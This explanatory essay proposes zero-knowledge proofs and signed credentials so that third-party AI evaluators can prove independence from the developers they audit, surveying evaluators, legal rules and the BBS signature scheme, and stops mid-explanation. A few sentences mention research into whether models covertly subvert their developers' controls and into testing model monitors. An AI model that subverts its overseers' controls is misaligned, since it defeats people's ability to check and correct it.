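# Zero-knowledge proofs of auditor independence for third-party AI evaluators

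## AI evaluators, their confidential clients and what a zero-knowledge proof is

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and engineers now use such proofs in digital currencies and identity systems. An organisation that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models could use one to prove that it has no disqualifying financial tie to the company whose model it is testing, while keeping its other customers' names confidential.

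An evaluator is an outside body that tests or audits an AI developer's models or safety practices. Laws and standards often use the word "auditor" instead. D stands for the developer under audit. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias the evaluator's judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could bias it. The evaluator's client list names everyone who pays it for anything other than the audit of D, and the amount each pays.

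### The evaluators and their hosts

The field is small and varied. METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, Goodfire works on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and SecureBio works on biological risks. Accenture, a consulting firm with clients in many industries, joined them in September 2026. Some evaluators also offer software. Apollo Research promotes Watcher, a monitoring product, and Transluce has Docent, a product for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Some customers for such products may be AI developers.

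AI evaluators are funded in several ways. METR says it is funded by donations, although developers it has worked with, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have also given it model access and tokens (units of model use that would otherwise cost money). In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either by paying them directly or by subsidizing their use of its models. Some assessors decline it. OpenAI also said that no payment depends on the result of an assessment. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable assessment, but assessors still want to be invited back.

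Accenture's case is the most awkward because the company is both Anthropic's paid evaluator and its customer. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, although it holds that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

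Until recently, evaluators worked mostly from outside the developers' companies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often receive limited model access, information and time, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. In the autumn of 2026, the leading developers began to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for a period.

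Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it would instead let outsiders see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but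 Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which METR had the right to tell readers and did.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors with different terms: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it set out to examine whether training, evaluations or internal use lead models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
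- METR intends two assessments. One looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and the other tests the systems that monitor its models, according to the passages from OpenAI that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduced.
- Goodfire analyses model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A tie of that kind would appear on no client list.
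- Transluce has a six-week pilot on OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, starting in early December.

Transluce published its terms in unusual detail. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it said that it takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers compute costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce also said that its access was not "employee-like", the level that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that promise.

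Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for conflicts of interest. The developer under audit therefore checks the evaluator's staff for conflicts, and outsiders have to take the result on trust. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, and Transluce will report its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises that standard for missing past consulting work, among other things.

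### Why an evaluator keeps its clients confidential

The most obvious reason is contractual. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers alongside its 2025 statement on external testing. Under one agreement, confidential information includes the agreement's terms, the evaluator's work product, and any information about OpenAI's business, customers or suppliers that the evaluator obtains through the work. Because the contract calls the evaluator a "supplier", the clause could, read literally, cover the bare fact that the evaluator works for OpenAI, at least until that fact becomes public. OpenAI has named several of its testers, so it does not seem to insist on that reading, but another client with similar wording might.

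Another of the OpenAI excerpts contains two exceptions to the duty of confidence that matter for a disclosure rule. The duty lapses two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires if it makes reasonable efforts to limit the disclosure and obtain confidential treatment. An evaluator under such a contract would probably be able to show its client relationships to a regulator with the legal power to demand them, but not to publish them.

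Another reason for confidentiality is that developers commission many tests before a model is public. OpenAI's excerpts treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. A competitor who learned only that a developer had hired a biosecurity evaluator in March could guess that a launch was near, and perhaps which capability had worried the developer's staff.

The clients also compete with one another. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same exercise, and each gave it access to its most capable internal models. Competitors will only do this if they believe that no information will pass between them through the evaluator. METR's precautions cover its relationships with developers as well as their technology. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a METR policy that sorts information,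 including its dealings with developers and its funding, into six levels, from public to internally siloed.

METR nevertheless names its main partners, and so do most of the evaluators above. For a nonprofit that works with five well-known developers, a cryptographic proof would add little to a plain list. A proof would be more useful to a commercial firm with hundreds of clients, most of them irrelevant to the audit and many with their own confidentiality clauses, or to a small specialist whose few contracts would reveal its clients' plans if disclosed.

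In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed that developers usually grant deep access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. They recommended mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles. An evaluator that had signed a confidentiality clause like OpenAI's would find it hard to comply if the disclosure had to be public. It would need its clients' permission, and a client with an unannounced product has little reason to give it.

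*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the privacy problem between an evaluator and a model owner in terms of sets of information. Let P<sub>E</sub> be the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R<sub>M</sub> the information the model owner requires from the evaluator. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. If the owner's private information also overlaps with what the evaluator requires from the owner, the problem is mutual.

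Bucknall and colleagues give mostly technical examples of evaluator secrets. An evaluator hides its test questions because the test would be spoiled if they ended up in a model's training data, and because some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, may be dangerous in themselves. It hides its methods and metrics so that developers do not build models simply to score well on them. Keeping these secrets is hard when the evaluator has to send its questions through an interface that the developer operates. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements neglect the evaluator's need for secrecy, and that without such protection it can be difficult to trust either the independence of an evaluation or its results.

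A client list fits the same scheme, except that the party asking about it is often a regulator or the public. Keeping the list private also stops outsiders from judging the evaluator's independence. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as information, such as the assurance that what an evaluator receives from a developer is accurate. A regulator who asks whether D is a client may therefore not need the list. An assurance that D is not on it would be enough, if the regulator had good reason to believe it.

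### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The usual introduction to zero-knowledge proofs uses two balls. Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben, who is colour-blind, suspects that they are the same colour. He holds one in each hand, shows them to Ana, then puts them behind his back and chooses at random, with even odds, whether to swap them. He shows them again and Ana tells him whether he swapped them. They repeat this twenty times.

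If the balls do differ in colour, Ana answers correctly every time and Ben accepts. Cryptographers call this property *completeness*: an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. (The word has nothing to do with whether a client list is complete, which is a separate and harder matter.)

If the balls are the same colour, Ana can only guess. She has a one-half chance of being right in each round and a (1/2)<sup>20</sup> chance, less than one in a million, of being right in all twenty. This property is called *soundness*. It means that the verifier has only a small chance of accepting a false statement, and more rounds can make that chance as small as anyone likes.

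The last property gives the method its name. Ben already knew whether he had swapped the balls, so a correct answer tells him nothing new except that Ana can see a difference. He never learns which ball is red. He could have written out the whole record of swaps and correct answers without Ana. The formal definition builds on this observation and calls a protocol *zero-knowledge* if the verifier, working alone, could have produced a record that nobody can tell from a real one.

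Ben's record therefore convinces only Ben, since he might have invented it. An evaluator that wants to convince the public needs another form of proof, in which the prover makes a single file that anyone can check later. The standard technique, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, replaces the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a short, unpredictable string. The prover cannot choose the challenges to suit itself, and the two sides don't need to communicate live.

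Four terms recur in any scheme of this sort.

The **prover** makes the proof and the **verifier** checks it. In a proof of independence, the evaluator is the prover because it holds the client list. The verifier may be a regulator, a member of the public or D itself.

A **commitment** is a short value that hides a piece of data but lets others detect whether the person who committed to the data later changes it. A simple version is c = H(L, r), where L is the client list, r is a long random number that the evaluator keeps secret and H is a hash function. If r were left out, anyone could hash a few likely client lists and see which one matched c.

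A **credential** (short for verifiable credential) is a statement about a person or organisation that an issuer has digitally signed and its holder can show to others. For example, an accountant might sign a statement of an evaluator's total income for the year. Anyone with the accountant's public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the text.

These parts suggest the outline of a proof of independence. The evaluator would commit to its client list, obtain signatures from outsiders on the facts behind it, and publish a proof that D is not on the committed list. The proof would not reveal any other name.

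### Earlier proofs in AI auditing

Researchers have already used zero-knowledge proofs in AI auditing, with the developer rather than the auditor as the prover. OATH, a protocol that Olive Franzese, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and Hamed Haddadi published in 2024, lets a company prove that its classifier's decisions meet a standard of fairness between groups without revealing the model. ZKMLOps, a framework from Filippo Scaramuzza and colleagues (2025), builds such proofs into how a company develops and runs its models, so that an auditor can check compliance without seeing confidential parts of the system. Both assume that the auditor, who checks the proofs, is honest.

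In a proof of auditor independence, the evaluator is the prover and its business relationships are the secret. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published or deployed a scheme for this purpose, although commitments, credentials and zero-knowledge proofs are established technology and independence rules are much older.

Proving facts about an evaluator's client list is harder in one respect than proving facts about a model. A model produces answers, so a verifier can check whether the answers customers receive come from the model the developer committed to. A client list, which summarises contracts, invoices and bank transfers, has no comparable output for an outsider to check. An evaluator that deletes a name before committing to the list can still produce a valid proof about the shortened version. Soundness protects the verifier against false statements about the committed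 data, but whether those data match the evaluator's real business depends on who else has signed to confirm them.

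## Turning independence rules into statements that can be checked

If D pays an evaluator for an audit, D is that evaluator's client, so the evaluator cannot truthfully prove otherwise. It may be able to prove that this audit is its only tie to D and that the audit stays within set limits. The client list defined above therefore leaves out the audit of D. An evaluator that takes no money from D, as Transluce says of its OpenAI pilot, can make the simpler claim that D is not a client, but most independence rules allow the developer to pay.

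To write the claim exactly, let G be a published list of D and its affiliated companies, K the audit contract, and W the period that the rule covers. The evaluator holds a record of every payment it received during W, with the payer, the contract and the amount. The claim has two parts:

1. Every payment from a member of G falls under K.
2. In each year of W, the payments from members of G add up to at most τR, where R is the evaluator's total income for that year and τ is the largest permitted share.

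If τ is 15% and the evaluator's income is $4 million, D may pay it up to $600,000, all of it under K.

The claim makes an exception for the audit contract, K, so if the parties can amend K freely, they can move a consulting project into it and the claim stays true. A regulator can prevent this by reading K, or at least a signed summary of its scope, date and maximum fee. Showing K to a regulator reveals nothing about the evaluator's other clients.

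Payments are only one kind of tie. Shares, jobs and family connections need their own statements, and existing rules differ on which of these ties matter.

### The rules for AI evaluators

From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, to hire a third party every year for an independent audit. Under section 10(d), a developer may not hire a third party if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

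The Act does not define "financial interest". In financial auditing the phrase usually means an investment, such as shares or a loan, and separate rules cover consulting contracts. On that reading, an evaluator could do a great deal of consulting for D and still comply. A wider reading would include any arrangement through which one party gains when the other does well, except the audit fee, which the Act expressly permits. Accenture is Anthropic's paid evaluator, its customer and its partner in a large joint investment, which could well be a financial interest on the wider reading but probably isn't on the narrower one.

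Section 10(d) also requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", which might bring in the accountants' definitions. The section does not mention affiliates, although the Act defines the word elsewhere, so it is unclear whether an evaluator with shares in D's parent company would count as independent. The state will have to settle these questions, or the parties will have to choose the strictest reading, before anyone can prove compliance.

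The Illinois ban applies to the developer, which has to know whether its evaluator has an interest in it. The developer can check its own investments, but it relies on the evaluator to disclose the evaluator's investments, and the evaluator may not want to reveal the rest of its financial records. The developer itself could therefore be the verifier of a proof about those investments.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, provides for "independent external" evaluations. An evaluator qualifies if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Dependence is a matter of degree, but the code doesn't quantify it. The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the question, and the Commission published the report as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose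 AI models*.

Anthropic's own test uses similar words. An evaluator should hold no equity and should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Embedded evaluators do depend on the developer operationally in at least one sense, because they work with its systems and, in Transluce's case, on devices that OpenAI supplies. Anthropic presumably means a dependence strong enough to affect the findings, but whether a dependence is that strong is a judgement that no database records.

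The closest published wording to "no other tie" is in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that those organisations "should not have other significant commercial business with them". The evaluators also should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on their findings. The word "other" allows for the audit fee, but "significant" leaves it unclear whether a $20,000 training course would count.

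The Forum's members are evaluators, and Transluce founded and chairs it. The members had already issued a longer document, AEF-1, in December 2025, which Transluce's *Governance* page describes as a standard and checklist. Bak-Coleman quotes its main independence clauses. Section 2.2 sets a condition: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.4 requires disclosure of potential conflicts, including equity, such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator, and simultaneous work for the provider or a direct competitor by anyone working on the evaluation.

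A duty to disclose limits what a proof can do. An evaluator with none of the listed ties could prove that it has nothing to disclose, but one with such a tie has to name it, and a proof about its other clients does not replace that disclosure.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no funding for others, and states in every public report which applies. It accepts no funding that depends on results and allows no AI developer organisational or financial control over its work. In principle, an outsider can check the funding statement against the developer's accounts. Control is harder to check, because a developer that supplies a third of an evaluator's income may have influence without any formal power.

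### Two older laws on auditing algorithms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines since 2023, has a much more exact independence rule. Under Article 37, the auditor must be independent of the provider and of any legal person connected to it. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor must not have sold them non-audit services related to the matters audited, and it must commit to selling them none in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same provider under the Article for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

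Most of this translates almost word for word into a claim about dated payments. The phrase "related to the matters audited" calls for judgement, but an evaluator can avoid this by proving the stronger claim that it sold D no non-audit services of any kind. The evaluator can't prove in advance that it will keep its commitment about the following year. It could only supply a second proof when that year is over.

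New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion decisions to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. Under the city's implementing rules, an auditor is not independent if it has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It is also not independent if, at any point during the audit, it has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a "direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in either.

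Records can show whether an auditor has a direct interest, but a computer can't test whether an interest is "material" without a numeric threshold, and the city didn't set one. The tests for employment and financial interests also apply only during the audit, so a consultant who finished unrelated work for the vendor the day before it began would pass them.

### How much income may come from one client

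None of the rules for AI evaluators limits fee dependence, the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one client. Brundage and colleagues recommended that audit firms avoid "material revenue dependence on any single client", and noted that other fields usually set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Those limits apply over different periods and have different consequences.

- The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the strictest rule, for credit rating agencies. Under its Rule 17g-5, a registered agency may not issue or maintain a rating that a client has solicited if that client provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year.
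- The international ethics code for accountants sets 15% for clients of public interest, such as listed companies. After two consecutive years above it, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the opinion is issued. After five, it must normally give up the client. For other clients the figure is 30%, over five consecutive years.
- The EU's 2014 audit regulation also uses 15% for public-interest clients, but only after three consecutive years. The auditor must then tell the client's audit committee, which may let it continue for at most two more years.

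Suppose an evaluator received 12%, 16% and 17% of its income from D over the last three years. Under the rating agency rule, it could not work for D. Under the accountants' code, it would have to consider an outside review, and under the EU regulation, it would not yet have to do anything. A proof that "fee dependence is within accepted limits" would be meaningless unless it specified the limit, the years covered and whether a share exactly equal to the limit is allowed.

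The SEC's experience also shows that self-reported figures can be wrong. In 2008, the SEC gave LACE Financial, a small rating agency, a temporary exemption from the 10% rule. Two years later, the SEC found that LACE's application had misstated the revenue from its largest customer.

Brundage and colleagues doubted that 10% or 15% would suit frontier AI, which has few developers and therefore few customers. The arithmetic supports them. If an evaluator earns all its income from n developers, at least one of them must supply 1/n or more. An evaluator therefore needs at least seven customers to keep each within 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, and they wrote in their own statement that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under its obligations. A specialist that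 wanted to stay below 10% might have to earn roughly equal amounts from most of the industry.

The other way to comply is to find income elsewhere. An evaluator with five developers as equal customers would need a quarter of its income from other sources to bring each developer's share down to 15%. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that an audit firm could stay under a limit more easily if it also served other AI companies or did work other than auditing. Oddly, this means a company of Accenture's size would easily pass any of these limits, while a small nonprofit that only did audits could fail them all. A higher limit for AI, perhaps near the accountants' 30%, seems more sensible than one that drives specialists into consulting.

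Whoever sets the limit must also decide what counts as income. Developers have given METR free model access and tokens, and OpenAI covers Transluce's compute costs. If D pays an evaluator $600,000 out of a total income of $4 million, D's share is 15%. If D also supplies model use worth $500,000 and the rule counts it, the share is $1.1 million out of $4.5 million, or about 24%. Donations lower D's share if R is total income, but not if R is total fees, the measure accountants use.

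### From each rule to a statement

The table below gives a checkable statement for each rule that has one. C is a published list of D's competitors. "Exact" means the rule becomes a yes-or-no fact about records, as long as those records are true and complete.

| Rule | Statement | Data needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other significant commercial business (AI Evaluator Forum) | During W, members of G paid the evaluator only under K | Payments with payer, date and contract; list G | Exact if the rule allows no other business; otherwise provable once someone fixes a threshold for "significant" |
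| No related non-audit services (Digital Services Act) | In the 12 months before the audit, no member of G paid the evaluator for non-audit work | The same, with the type of work | Exact for the past year; the next year is a promise |
| No financial interest in either direction (Illinois General Assembly) | The evaluator holds no shares, options or debt of D, and D holds none of the evaluator's | Investment records and share registers | Exact for direct holdings; indirect ones need a threshold |
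| No simultaneous employment (a disclosure question in AEF-1) | During the audit, no team member received pay from D or a company in C | Team list, payrolls, list C | Exact |
| Cooling-off period (Brundage and colleagues) | No team member worked for D in the m months before the audit | Employment histories | Provable once someone fixes m |
| No result-dependent pay (most rules) | The fee in K is a fixed sum | The contract | Exact for written terms; unwritten expectations are a matter of judgement |
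| Limit on fee dependence (accountants, rating agencies) | Payments from G were at most τR in each of the last y years | Total income; payments from G | Provable once someone fixes τ and y |
| No control by a rival (absent from AEF-1) | No company in C owns more than v% of the evaluator or supplies more than τ of its income | Share register, payments, list C | Provable once someone fixes v and τ |
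| No financial, operational or management dependence (European Commission) | None that covers the whole rule; income shares and board seats cover parts of it | Accounts, board records | A matter of judgement |
| Objective and impartial judgement (New York City) | None | None | A matter of judgement |

Someone other than the evaluator should set G and C. An evaluator that wrote its own list of D's affiliates could leave out the subsidiary that pays it.

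A rule about staff moves is easy to satisfy if it has no look-back period, a span of time before the audit that also counts. Bak-Coleman gives several examples from AEF-1. METR's assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show the move. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

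A 48-month look-back would be easy to put into a statement, but it might disqualify much of the field. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that long cooling-off periods could be too restrictive where experts are scarce. They suggested letting a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, without leading the audit. They also noted that a lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work. A proof about the lead auditor's employment history would not reveal this.

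Discussions about a future job are even harder to check than past salaries, because a conversation over lunch leaves no payslips or tax records. The evaluator's staff can sign a declaration that they have no offers pending, and a proof can show that all of them signed, but it can't show that they told the truth.

**Equity.** Brundage and colleagues proposed that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer, and that everyone else on the audit disclose what they hold. Excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified people, because many experts on frontier AI own such shares. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

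Indirect holdings need a threshold, because a statement that the auditor has no interest in D, even indirectly, would be false for almost anyone with a pension. For example, if an auditor has $50,000 in an index fund that keeps 2% of its money in a listed company, and a stake in D makes up a tenth of that company's value, the auditor's exposure to D is $100.

**Contingent fees.** This is the one row where a zero-knowledge proof adds little, because anyone who reads the contract K can see whether the fee is fixed. D already has K, and the regulator can ask for it. An auditor on a fixed fee still wants to be invited back, and no contract term removes that wish. Brundage and colleagues therefore preferred payment models that avoid direct financial dependence on the audited company, and hoped to see progress towards them by the end of 2026.

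**Rivals and investors.** An evaluator with a stake in D's failure is no more impartial than one with a stake in its success. Bak-Coleman points out that section 2.2 of AEF-1 concerns control by the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching it. Investment can create a weaker tie. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the work. The Illinois Act would bar Anthropic, but not OpenAI, from hiring Goodfire as its auditor.

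A complete ban on ties to D's competitors would go too far, because it would rule out any evaluator with as much experience as METR, which has worked with four rival developers in a single exercise. American heart specialists use a less strict rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Bak-Coleman reports that a panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations concerned. For an evaluator, a limit on ownership and on income from any one rival would serve much the same purpose.

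Ties to D's investors are also hard to check, because D's smaller investors may not be public and D may be as reluctant to show the evaluator its shareholder list as the evaluator is to show D its clients. Limiting the rule to shareholders above a fixed size, say 5% or 10%, would at least keep the list short. Google, for example, both owns shares in Anthropic and competes with it, so one company can appear on both the investor and competitor lists.

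### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, which their code calls independence of mind, is a mental state in which the auditor reaches a conclusion without giving way to pressures that would compromise it. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a "reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the auditor's judgement was compromised.

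No proof can establish independence in fact. An evaluator with no ties to D may still admire D's founders or fear losing access if its report is harsh, while one with a large contract may be scrupulously fair. Records of payments and shareholdings are evidence of incentives to be biased, but neither an accountant nor a cryptographer can determine from them whether the evaluator is biased.

Independence in appearance is more promising, because it depends on circumstances, many of which leave records. A proof can show a sceptical outsider that the evaluator has no other contract with D and receives less than 15% of its income from D. But the test for appearance is what an informed observer would conclude, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement is true. An outsider who sees only the proof has to accept the rule-maker's list of the ties that matter, whereas one who can read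 the client list might notice a tie that the rules don't cover.

Much of the current criticism of AI evaluators concerns ties that no rule covers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the Forum's twelve members and reports shared funders, overlapping boards and people who had moved between them and the industry. One METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member, Guidelight, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Many of the organisations grew with money from charities associated with effective altruism. None of this shows that their findings are biased, and such ties are hardly surprising in a young field with few experts. But a reasonable outsider might still want to know about them, and a proof about paying clients would not reveal them.

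In the later article, Bak-Coleman invents a case in which an evaluator passes every formal check. A man co-founds an AI developer with his sister, and their father invests in it. He gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the developer, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. On the day he signs his report, he holds no shares in the developer, draws no salary from it and has never billed it for consulting. With a short enough cooling-off period, every statement in the table could be true. A rule-maker could add statements about siblings' shares, donations from an investor's charity and pending job offers, but would have to think of each one before the audit began.

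## Getting the facts signed by someone else

An evaluator that received $900,000 from D could enter $600,000 in its records, commit to them, and publish a valid proof that D supplied no more than 15% of its $4 million income. A proof about data the evaluator entered itself shows only that its claim is consistent with that data.

Writing on how to hide data often doesn't cover how to establish where the data came from. The UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), for example, has a chapter on zero-knowledge proofs but deliberately omits digital signatures and other ways of establishing the data's source. A proof of independence depends mostly on that source, because it has to show both that the hidden figures satisfy the rule and that a named outsider signed exactly those figures.

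### Who could sign each fact

| Fact | Possible signer | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year, by client and contract | The evaluator's accountant | Whether the accountant saw every invoice |
| Payments received | The evaluator's bank | What each payment was for; accounts at other banks |
| Shares in D | The keeper of D's share register, or the evaluator's broker | Shares held through intermediaries or other brokers |
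| A team member's past jobs | The former employer | Jobs elsewhere; unpaid advice |
| The evaluator's professional standing | An accreditation body | Anything that happened after the last inspection |

The accountant is the most useful signer, because a revenue ledger links each payment to a client and a contract. Accountants already sell a suitable service, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which they carry out a fixed set of checks and report the findings without giving an overall opinion. An evaluator could ask its accountant to match every ledger entry to an invoice and a bank receipt, then sign the ledger in a machine-readable form.

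A bank has less reason than an accountant to please one small customer, but it also knows less. It sees that a company paid $50,000 on 3 March, but not whether the money was for an audit or a consulting project. If D pays through a reseller, the bank may see only the reseller's name.

Shareholdings are harder to certify. If D is a private company, D or its agent keeps the list of shareholders and can say whether the evaluator is on it. If D is publicly traded, its register may name brokers and custodians instead of the people who own the shares. A broker's statement is then better evidence, but each broker knows only its own accounts and can't rule out shares held elsewhere.

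D is the best-informed outsider about some ties, because it knows whom it has paid and employed. It can sign a statement about this without exposing the evaluator's other clients. But D usually wants its chosen evaluator to qualify, so a statement from D's financial auditor would be stronger evidence. Neither could attest to fee dependence, because they don't know the evaluator's total income.

The evaluator's other clients could in principle sign statements of what they paid it. But a verifier would need the clients' public keys to check the signatures, and those keys would reveal who the clients are. Cryptographers have designed credentials that hide which member of an approved group signed, but every client would have to adopt these credentials.

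### Issuer, holder and verifier

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a general format for signed facts, the Verifiable Credentials Data Model. It became a standard in November 2019, according to Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials*, and version 2.0 followed in May 2025. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reported that W3C published seven related standards together, and that its chief executive listed organisations' identities among their uses.

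The model has three main roles, which W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025) illustrates with a university degree. The university is the issuer, the graduate is the holder, and an employer who checks the degree would be the verifier. In a proof of independence, the evaluator is the holder and its accountant is one of the issuers. According to Dublin Core, a person, an institution or a machine can play any of the roles, so the model doesn't exclude firms.

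The holder can present a credential without contacting the issuer, so an accountant who signs a ledger in January does not have to learn which developer the evaluator audits in June.

A valid signature doesn't make a claim true, as W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023), then still a draft, stated explicitly. The draft let issuers attach evidence to help verifiers decide how far to believe a claim. An accountant, for example, might attach a list of the checks it had made. By November 2023, the draft also called for verifiers to assess the issuer under their own policies before relying on a credential.

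Somebody has to write such a policy for evaluators, because otherwise an evaluator could set up a company, call it an accountancy firm and have it sign anything. The obvious solution is for the regulator to publish a list of the accountants, banks and registries whose keys it accepts.

Approved accountants have a conflict of interest too, since the evaluator pays them, but they could lose their licence, and a regulator could require that the evaluator be a small part of their business. The regulator could also ask for a second signer, the evaluator's bank. The evaluator would then prove that the yearly totals in the accountant's and the bank's credentials match, without showing either figure. The totals would rarely match exactly, because accountants usually record income when the evaluator earns it and banks record it when it arrives. The accountant would therefore also have to sign a reconciliation.

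Secrecy makes a careless or dishonest issuer more dangerous because clients and former employees can't check a hidden client list for errors. If the evaluator published the list, one of them might notice a missing name.

### An anonymous credential, step by step

To check an ordinary digital signature, a verifier needs the whole signed document. If the evaluator blacks out one client's name, the check fails. An anonymous credential avoids this by letting the holder show some of the signed values and prove statements about the rest. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya made such credentials practical in papers published from 2001 to 2004. They designed signature schemes so that a holder could efficiently prove, in zero knowledge, that it had a signature on values it did not reveal.

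The main example today is BBS, named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham. They introduced it in 2004 as part of a scheme for signing on behalf of a group, according to *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025). Camenisch and Lysyanskaya soon adapted it for credentials, and Stefano Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu shortened the signature in 2023. The survey *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes BBS as a popular choice for current projects.

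Suppose an accountant signs five values: the evaluator's name, the year, the evaluator's total income, its income from D's group, and the credential's expiry date. BBS works with points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add two points or multiply a point by a whole number, but no one knows a practical way to recover the number from the result with an ordinary computer. Everyone uses the same published points P, Q and H<sub>1</sub> to H<sub>5</sub>. The steps below are slightly simplified.

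1. **The accountant makes a key.** It chooses a secret number x and publishes X = xQ.
2. **It signs all five values at once.** It turns them into numbers m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>5</sub> and computes B = P + m<sub>1</sub>H<sub>1</sub> + … + m<sub>5</sub>H<sub>5</sub>. It then takes another number, e, and computes A = B/(x + e), where the division means multiplying by an inverse. The signature is the pair (A, e).
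3. **The evaluator checks the signature.** It has all the values, so it can compute B itself. A function called a pairing lets it confirm that (x + e)A = B by using the public key X, without learning x.
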